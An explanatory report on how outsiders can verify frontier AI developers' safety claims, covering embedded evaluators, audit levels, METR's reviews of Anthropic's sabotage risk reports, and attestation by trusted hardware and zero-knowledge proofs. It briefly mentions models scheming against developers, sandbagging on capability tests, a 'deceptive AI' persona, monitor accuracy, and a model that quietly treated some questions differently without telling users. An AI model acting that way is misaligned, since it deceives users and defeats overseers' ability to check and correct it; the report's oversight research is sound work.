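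Companies have also given selected testers the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to a warning, which tests of the model alone cannot examine. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its main example, the July attack on Hugging Face, is hard to rebut, because a pre-release test would not have covered the internal prototype that took part.

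A reviewer learns more by reading the company's own risk report, in which it argues that its models are acceptably safe. The company gives the reviewer a confidential version, along with some of the evidence behind it. The reviewer can find weak reasoning and ask for more information, but still depends on the company for most of the facts.

An audit compares a company with a standard, while embedding gives an evaluator access to the company, though people often treat the two as points on the same scale. An agreement on thresholds would need both a standard and access. Without an agreed standard, an embedded evaluator could learn a great deal about a company and still be unable to rule on whether it had complied. An auditor with little access can only check the paperwork, even if the standard is precise.

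The Frontier Model Forum groups its members' use of outside evaluators by purpose. Evaluators may *confirm* a company's work by re-running its tests, examining whether the tests measure the right thing, or checking whether the conclusion follows from the results. They may check the *robustness* of that work by applying their own methods, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Or they may *supplement* the company's staff with expertise it lacks.

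Confirmation is the closest of these to checking a threshold. The Forum says it would help to have someone else repeat the tests when, for example, a developer reports that a model fell just short of a dangerous level of ability in AI research. It also acknowledges that repeating tests is expensive and that models do not give the same answers every time. It adds that a review of the test design cannot catch a mistake that appears only when the test runs, and that a review of the written argument covers the safeguards as the company designed them, which may differ from how they work in practice.

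According to the Forum, the developer decides when to bring in outside evaluators and how deeply they look. That is reasonable for a company that wants help, but it is a poor way to reassure a rival, who cannot know what the company left out of scope.

### What an audit would examine

In 2025 Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed a more systematic check, the *third-party compliance review*, in which an independent party assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Many developers publish these frameworks, which set out the capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add. The review goes further than the Forum's confirmation of a test result because it covers what the company did about the result. But the company still writes the framework, so a company with an undemanding one could pass easily.

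Homewood is also one of the many authors of the January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, which goes further. An auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and would also compare its practices with the law and the best practice in the industry. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
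- theft of models or user data, and tampering with them
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

The proposed audits would cover the whole organisation, because a model can pass every test even if it is easy to steal or managers ignore the safety staff. Auditors would therefore need some access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff and information about how the company allocates its computing power. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive documents to a few members of the audit team on its own premises. An AI system might analyse material too sensitive even for that and report only a summary.

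#### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how confident they can be in an audit's conclusions.

AAL-1 matches the best practice at the time of the proposal, which recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The auditor takes much of the company's information on trust and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, which the proposal sets as the near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less on trust, and at AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for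 technical and organisational reasons.

The audit levels differ in how far they could support a company's claim that it has no model above an agreed limit. An AAL-1 audit might support the statement that one named model scored below the limit. An AAL-2 audit might add that the auditor looked through the company's records and found no stronger model. An auditor would need to reach AAL-4 to tell a rival that the company was not hiding one. If companies expect each other to cheat, as Shavit's design assumes, they would need an AAL-4 audit, which does not exist yet. The lower levels are more useful where the main worry is carelessness or wishful thinking.

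The proposal also includes safeguards for the auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors, much as a US board supervises the accountants who audit public companies. There is a separate dispute over who should choose and pay the auditors.

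#### Is there anything to audit against?

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this vocabulary. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra sees useful roles for outside evaluators but wants the evidence made public, because a field that relies on private judgements will struggle to develop standards.

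The objection is strong for claims about a model's intentions, but much weaker for a claim such as "we trained no model with more than $10^{26}$ operations", which an auditor could check against the records today. METR has also been cautious about the word "audit", explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

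### How METR reviews a risk report

METR's reviews for Anthropic are the best public record of an outsider examining a company's private evidence. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued there was very little risk of either model sabotaging its work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe.

In August 2025, a small METR team received a draft of the full report with the proposed redactions marked. The team also saw a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

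METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on the relevant abilities, and that Anthropic had no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read them. It also asked to interview employees who had not read them, so that it could compare their accounts with the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Comparing accounts this way is a good way to look for misrepresentation, but one interview is too few to find much.

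After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

1. how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
2. a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
3. how much more effective computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones
4. whether training had put pressure on the model's written-out reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour
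5. whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on

Anthropic first answered the fourth question by saying that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that this might not be true and revised parts of its report. For the third question, Anthropic supplied estimates that METR could not directly verify, which shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic answered the last question by saying that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks.

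METR also assessed what kind of material Anthropic had redacted and how much, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether anything missing mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. At METR's request, Anthropic added some information about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between its models.

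METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticisms.

#### The Opus 4.6 review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* repeated the exercise in early 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR asked more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic had cited intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR thought that "public safety and operational security" would describe the last one better, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Otherwise it accepted the redactions.

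METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found the argument less convincing. Anthropic had based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and in the final results none of the 16 thought the model could do it. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and recommended a more rigorous test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* later explained that Anthropic had fallen back on a survey of 16 people for a related risk report because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy.

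METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anyone deciding whether a company may release a new model, or start using it internally, won't yet have that evidence.

METR dropped several objections and downgraded others after Anthropic gave explanations in private correspondence, which the public cannot check. One downgraded issue concerned an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks and that people had given those a basic check. METR remained slightly uncertain but reduced the issue from significant to minor. Readers want a trusted reviewer to assess such explanations, but they have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

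#### Who could stop publication

METR showed Anthropic the 2025 review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaked secrets, and Anthropic made no changes. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It did not use that right, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

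In the spring of 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

The older terms, which let a company veto a review, lasted a while longer for smaller reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a fairly lightweight review that was based only on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed. They published it on 20 October without redactions. For the review that METR published on 5 November, which drew on much wider access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any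 finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its new arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms in more detail. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations, each with its own agreement. Apollo Research published much of its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, published much of its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

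| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff. SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators, with less access | Apollo Research (six people for four months), Transluce (six weeks), METR and Goodfire. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff |
| Access | Workspace, company equipment and internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | An agreed scope for each assessor, such as selected models, training records and internal tests |
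| Right to publish | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within predefined categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information. Apollo's terms exclude redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
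| Delay | EconoTimes mentions no right to delay | OpenAI can ask for a delay. It receives Transluce's report before release |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot |

The greatest difference is in access. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. It will have a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited reasoning, some of OpenAI's tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

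The other assessors have different jobs, according to OpenAI plans quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the run. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and in the Forum's terms it is closer to supplementation than to confirmation.

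Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had volunteered at all and thought its partners were credible, but he considered Altman's promise unmet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

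Von Arx's complaint about conversations is important because employees help evaluators find out what they are missing. An evaluator with a narrow scope can answer the agreed question well without learning that a different one was more important. Anthropic's terms are better in this respect, although each additional person with wide access could leak secrets. OpenAI's plan has the advantage of using four organisations with different methods, while Anthropic relies mostly on METR for its deepest scrutiny.

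Neither arrangement would let a reader compare the two companies, because the evaluators are looking at different things under different conditions, and METR's work at OpenAI concerns only one training run. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare, and that repeating one may require access to the model's weights. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other evaluators who use the standard.

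#### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that this comparison is badly wrong because a bank examiner represents the state, whereas Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

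Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the complaint, and METR's November review shows that METR is willing to contradict the company in public. But the argument about authority still holds, because both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but the two have not settled the details. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel, even if nobody mentions it. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

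### When an evaluator finds a breach

Suppose two companies have agreed not to use any model above a certain level of hacking ability, even internally, until they have built a particular safeguard. An evaluator embedded in one of them discovers that its engineers have been using such a model for three weeks. The company does not deny this, but it wants the passage about it removed from the evaluator's report because the model's existence and test scores are trade secrets.

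Anthropic could not block METR's report, but it could require METR to remove anything in the predefined categories, and Anthropic would decide what belonged in them. A test score for a secret model might well qualify. The important question is whether METR could then still publish the bare conclusion that Anthropic had broken the agreement.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It published this view even though Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in the related speed-up assessment.

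*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR also brought out a difference between Anthropic's public and confidential accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

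METR has published an unwelcome finding about a threshold while Anthropic kept much of the evidence secret. This case was easier than the hypothetical one, because METR found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed but did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise to a competitor. A company facing that accusation would have far more reason to interpret the redaction categories broadly, and EconoTimes describes no way to appeal the company's decision.

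At OpenAI, the result would depend on which assessor made the discovery. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, would not let OpenAI remove the finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to remove the evidence, and Apollo could explain how that affected its conclusions. If Apollo had learned of the model from an employee, it would also need a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation. OpenAI could refuse to give the statement, and Apollo could report the refusal.

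Transluce could not publish anything about the breach if OpenAI used the model only internally. That is a serious gap for any agreement about thresholds, because a company's most capable model may pose the most risk during the months when it is used only internally. Transluce could raise its concerns directly with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would receive the unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation.

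If Transluce's public report did not mention an internal model, the other company in the agreement could not tell whether Transluce had found a breach. A note that redactions had affected the conclusions would help only slightly, unless it also indicated in which direction. Transluce's published terms do not provide for informing a regulator or another company, and they do not require the committee to do anything after it reads the full report.

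## Attestation by hardware and cryptography

Anyone who relies on an embedded evaluator's report has to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator has to trust the company for some of the facts. Hardware and cryptography can replace part of that trust by letting a developer prove certain things about a model, such as its score on a test, to people who never see the model.

### From a hash to a signed report

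A *hash* is a number, usually 256 binary digits long, that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a model in March without revealing the model. If an inspector hashes the model on a server in June and gets the same number, it is the same model. But a hash cannot show that two models are similar, because training a model for one more hour, or rounding its weights to save memory, changes the hash completely.

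A *digital signature* shows who issued a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and can publish the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Chip makers combine the two to produce an attestation:

1. The maker builds a private key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key with its own signature.
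2. When a protected program starts, the chip hashes the software that it has loaded, from the low-level firmware upwards. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and any result that the program wants to include, such as a test score.
4. A reader checks the maker's signature, then the chip's signature, and then compares the measurements with the hashes of software that the reader has examined.

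This chain of trust ends with the chip maker. Anyone relying on the attestation has to trust that the maker designed the chip well and kept its own keys safe.

The protected program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that hides the data it is processing, even from the machine's operator. Cloud companies sell this service as *confidential computing*.

### A test in which both sides keep their secrets

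A developer does not want to give its model to an auditor, and the auditor does not want to give its questions to the developer, which could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed for this situation.

The developer supplies the model. The auditor supplies the questions and the code that asks and marks them, after agreeing on both with a regulator. The basic software for the TEE is public. The audit then runs as follows:

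1. A TEE starts up from the public software, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and issues a signed report that ties the public key to that software.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. They encrypt their material so that only this TEE can read it, and send it in.
3. The TEE decrypts the model and the test, and hashes them. It runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system.
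4. The test code produces one overall result. The TEE signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

The same design also applies when people use the model. Another TEE fetches the audit statement from the log and loads the developer's model, but stops if the model's hash does not match. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the user's prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is harmful, the user can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

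Members of the public can rebuild the TEE's software from the published instructions and confirm that it has the right hash. They can also check every signature and see what score a model got on a test, with both the model and the test identified by their hashes. They cannot see the questions, so they depend on the regulator to judge whether the test was good.

#### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which worked only with ordinary processors, not with the graphics processing units (GPUs) that normally run large models. They therefore used a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and rounded its weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ToxicChat (which tests whether a model produces toxic replies) and a summarising task.

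| | Processor with TEE | Processor without TEE | GPU without TEE, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE reduced speed by only about 10 percent, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining cost came from using an ordinary processor. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The overall ratio they report, 21.7, fits the processor without a TEE.

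A short quiz would be affordable. Speed is the bigger problem. 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and a million would take six days, so tests in which a model works on long software tasks would be impractical.

The design lets a TEE certify that a small model is a version of a larger one with rounded weights, so that a developer can audit the small model and release the large one. But the rounded model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, partly because it could also process less text at once. If the agreed limit is a maximum level of ability, the rounded model might pass an audit that the full model would fail.

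Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. The same audit could run on several makers' hardware, so that readers could choose which signature to believe. But then a fault in any one TEE could expose the model or the questions.

### What current AI chips offer

The prototype's slowness is weak evidence of how fast today's hardware runs. Nvidia's two most recent families of data-centre chips in wide use, Hopper and Blackwell, support confidential computing on the GPU itself. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes a Google Cloud service that combines a Hopper H100 with a protected area on an Intel processor.

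The loss of speed can now be small. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that an H100 processed 4 to 8 percent less text with the protection on, and that the loss shrank as the workload grew. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent with well-chosen settings, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software at its default settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Even a 40 percent loss is far below the fivefold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues hoped a GPU version might achieve.

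Asad and Grunseid's tests also covered encrypted traffic between GPUs in one machine, whereas Schnabl and colleagues had noted in 2025 that confidential computing could not yet use several GPUs together. Training a frontier model is a much harder case because it takes thousands of chips in many machines.

A shared system would also have to cover companies that use different chips. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), GPU-based trusted execution environments exist only on certain Nvidia hardware, and extending them widely would require costly changes to systems built on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Inferentia or Huawei's Ascend chips. An agreement that relied on Nvidia's signatures therefore could not verify all its members in the same way.

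Companies could also use attestation to protect their models from theft. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs sketched a scheme in which a security chip measures each stage of a machine's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* records that they called it early work. A developer that built such a system for its own security would already have much of what it needs to provide attestation to others.

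### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, it could show that the language model with a certain published fingerprint produces a certain reply to a certain text. Anyone can check the proof later without having the model or trusting a chip maker.

Running a model consists of a very long series of simple calculations. The developer records the intermediate results, fixes them with hashes so that it cannot change them later, and expresses the rules they must obey as equations between polynomials (expressions such as $x^2+3x+1$). The checker tests these equations at a few random points and does not have to repeat the whole calculation. This works because two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point. If $P$ and $Q$ are different, neither has a degree above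 $d$, and $r$ is a random choice from $N$ numbers, then

$$\Pr[P(r)=Q(r)]\le\frac{d}{N}$$

With a degree of one million and $N=2^{124}$, the chance that a false equation passes is less than one in $10^{31}$.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could generate a proof in under 15 minutes per inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules.

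*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a system that works in two phases. First, the developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A GPU then produces a proof for each request, which the user can check on an ordinary computer. The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the computation needed for a proof depends on that number rather than the total. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single request of that length, and less per request when it handles many together.

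The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that handles longer texts but does not fully hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides recent measurements of zkLLM for comparison. The three systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check it | Hides weights |
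|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | about 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

Making the proof still takes far longer than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times the normal GPU time, or 94 times compared with a heavily loaded server. Solberg's figure for Sable is 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. No company would pay that for every reply, but one could afford it for a small sample or for the few thousand answers in an agreed test.

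FlashProve's proofs also cover less than the headlines suggested. They handle at most 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text. According to Solberg, each proof by default confirms only the model's single most likely next token, though an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule. Models usually pick at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. Sable does, and it can handle 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes.

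#### Is it the same model?

Even if these systems were faster, their proofs would still require exact arithmetic. Companies run models with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the chip and on how many requests it is handling. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, set to always choose the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input.

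FlashProve and Sable prove statements about a version of the model that uses whole numbers. FlashProve's version disagreed with the 16-bit original about the most likely next token 6.8 percent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. For Sable the figure was 13.7 percent. Song's main objection to such systems in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is that the version in the proof is not the one customers use. Song proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead, but this method takes 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

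A developer could also avoid the mismatch by giving customers the whole-number version. Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 2 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so customers might not mind. But the developer would have to rebuild its service around the proof system, and it would need a good reason to do that.

### Choosing between hardware and proofs

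Trusted hardware adds a few percent to a computation's running time, while a zero-knowledge proof takes 40 to 95 times as long as the original computation. Trusted hardware can also run any program, including a complete test and its scoring.

Each method has an advantage in confidentiality. A developer that makes zero-knowledge proofs can keep its weights on its own machines, so they can't leak through a TEE. But the developer sees the auditor's questions because it has to run the model on them. Only the TEE design keeps both the model and the test secret, which could be reason enough to choose it for tests about biological weapons or hacking.

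Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust than hardware attestation. Song objects that hardware attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics that anyone can study and on the software that checks the proof, though that software can also have mistakes. FlashProve's developers wrote a machine-checked proof that their method is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they will not promise that their paper, the machine-checked version and the program people run all match. Errors in the program that makes the proofs are less worrying to the checker, because a sound checking program would reject a false result, but those errors could still leak the AI developer's secrets.

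Trusted hardware seems more practical today for running whole tests under an agreement between companies. Cryptographic proofs are better suited to occasional checks on particular model replies, especially where the two sides cannot agree on a chip maker to trust.

### Checking how a company trained a model

Some agreed limits would concern training, where these methods are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports zero-knowledge proofs of training that took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Those times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, while a frontier model trains on trillions.

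Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid most of the work of verification by checking only samples. They consider a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a private model (train it further) on the customer's data. The customer never gets the model's weights but wants to know whether the company did the training as agreed.

AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers (the stages through which data passes) for some of the training steps, such as four layers for eight steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer, so it can't change the numbers later without being detected. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) repeats their calculations and compares the results with the saved numbers, allowing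 for small rounding differences. The training itself runs at full speed on ordinary chips, and the TEE never has to hold the whole model.

If $k$ blocks are wrong and the customer checks a random fraction $\pi$ of them all, the chance of finding at least one wrong block is roughly

$$1-(1-\pi)^k$$

If 100 out of 1,000 blocks are wrong, checking ten blocks finds a problem about 65 percent of the time. If only one block is wrong, the same check finds it 1 percent of the time, so this method is much better at finding large departures from the agreed training than small ones. The customer can also concentrate on the blocks that matter most, and must keep secret which blocks it will check until the company has sent all the hashes.

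Recording the evidence slowed training of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11 to 28 percent, depending on block size. The evidence took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger models, but a full frontier training run would require an enormous amount of storage.

AFTUNE can also check a model's replies, but Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors in a common 16-bit format were too large for this check to be meaningful. The more precise 32-bit format worked well. Companies mostly use 16 bits or fewer to save money, so they would have to change how they run the model, at least for the replies they wanted others to check.

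AFTUNE resembles Shavit's 2023 design, in which inspectors compare a developer's training records with snapshots from its chips. But AFTUNE's customer supplies the training data and already knows what the job should look like. An inspector checking a rival developer would have neither advantage, and would have to find out separately whether the developer had done other training that it never recorded.

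### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer announces, "Our new model scored 31 on the agreed hacking test, below the limit of 40. It is the model our customers use, and it is safe." Attestation supports some of these claims much better than others.

A signed report from a trusted execution environment (TEE) is strong evidence that a particular test gave a particular score, as long as the chip is sound. The report ties the score to one exact model and one exact test, and the developer cannot quietly drop a bad run from it or substitute another file. How much the score means depends on the test and on whether the model performed as well as it could.

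An audit report alone does not show that the audited model is the one in use, because the developer could release a different model the next day. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator currently has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one a company serves. FlashProve and the second half of the Attestable Audits design fill this gap by attaching evidence to each reply. DiFR needs less computation and compares replies with those of a trusted copy of the model, but the checker needs the weights.

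Confirming that a system runs the right weights does not establish how it behaves, because the company can add hidden instructions, filter the answers or send some questions elsewhere. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which at first treated some questions about developing frontier AI differently without telling users. After public complaints, Anthropic made the system openly pass those questions to another model, Opus 4.8. A useful attestation therefore has to cover the software and instructions around the model as well as the weights. Song's design includes the hidden instructions in the developer's commitment.

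Evidence about one model also cannot rule out that a company is using a second one internally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes possible rules under which companies would send an independent body the fingerprint of every saved version of a model, and would need approval before using a model, even internally. Checking that the list of fingerprints was complete would still require monitoring the computing power itself.

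Attestation shows what computation took place, not how a model would behave in other situations, so it does not support the claim that the model is safe. It can make a test result easier for outsiders to check, but a safety claim that rests on the wrong kind of evidence remains what Seth and Sankarapu call fragile. People may mistake a valid signature for evidence of safety, much as they may mistake the padlock in a web browser, which shows only that the connection is secure, for evidence that a shop is honest.

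### Could the hardware withstand a state?

The most serious objection to trusted hardware is that, in an arms control agreement between countries, the machines would be in the hands of the state under inspection, which might have enormous resources and a strong reason to cheat. Confidential computing is a commercial product that protects customers from a cloud company, or from someone who has broken into its systems. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verifying international agreements warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a state trying to cheat. According to noze, Nvidia's own paper on the H100's protections puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" outside their scope.

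*Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that what verification requires depends on how sensitive the computations are. For less sensitive ones, confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell chips is already usable on a limited scale. For the most sensitive, the paper acknowledges that governments would need to invest heavily in data centre security and special verification equipment. It estimates that developing a system that could scale as needed might take a few years of intense work.

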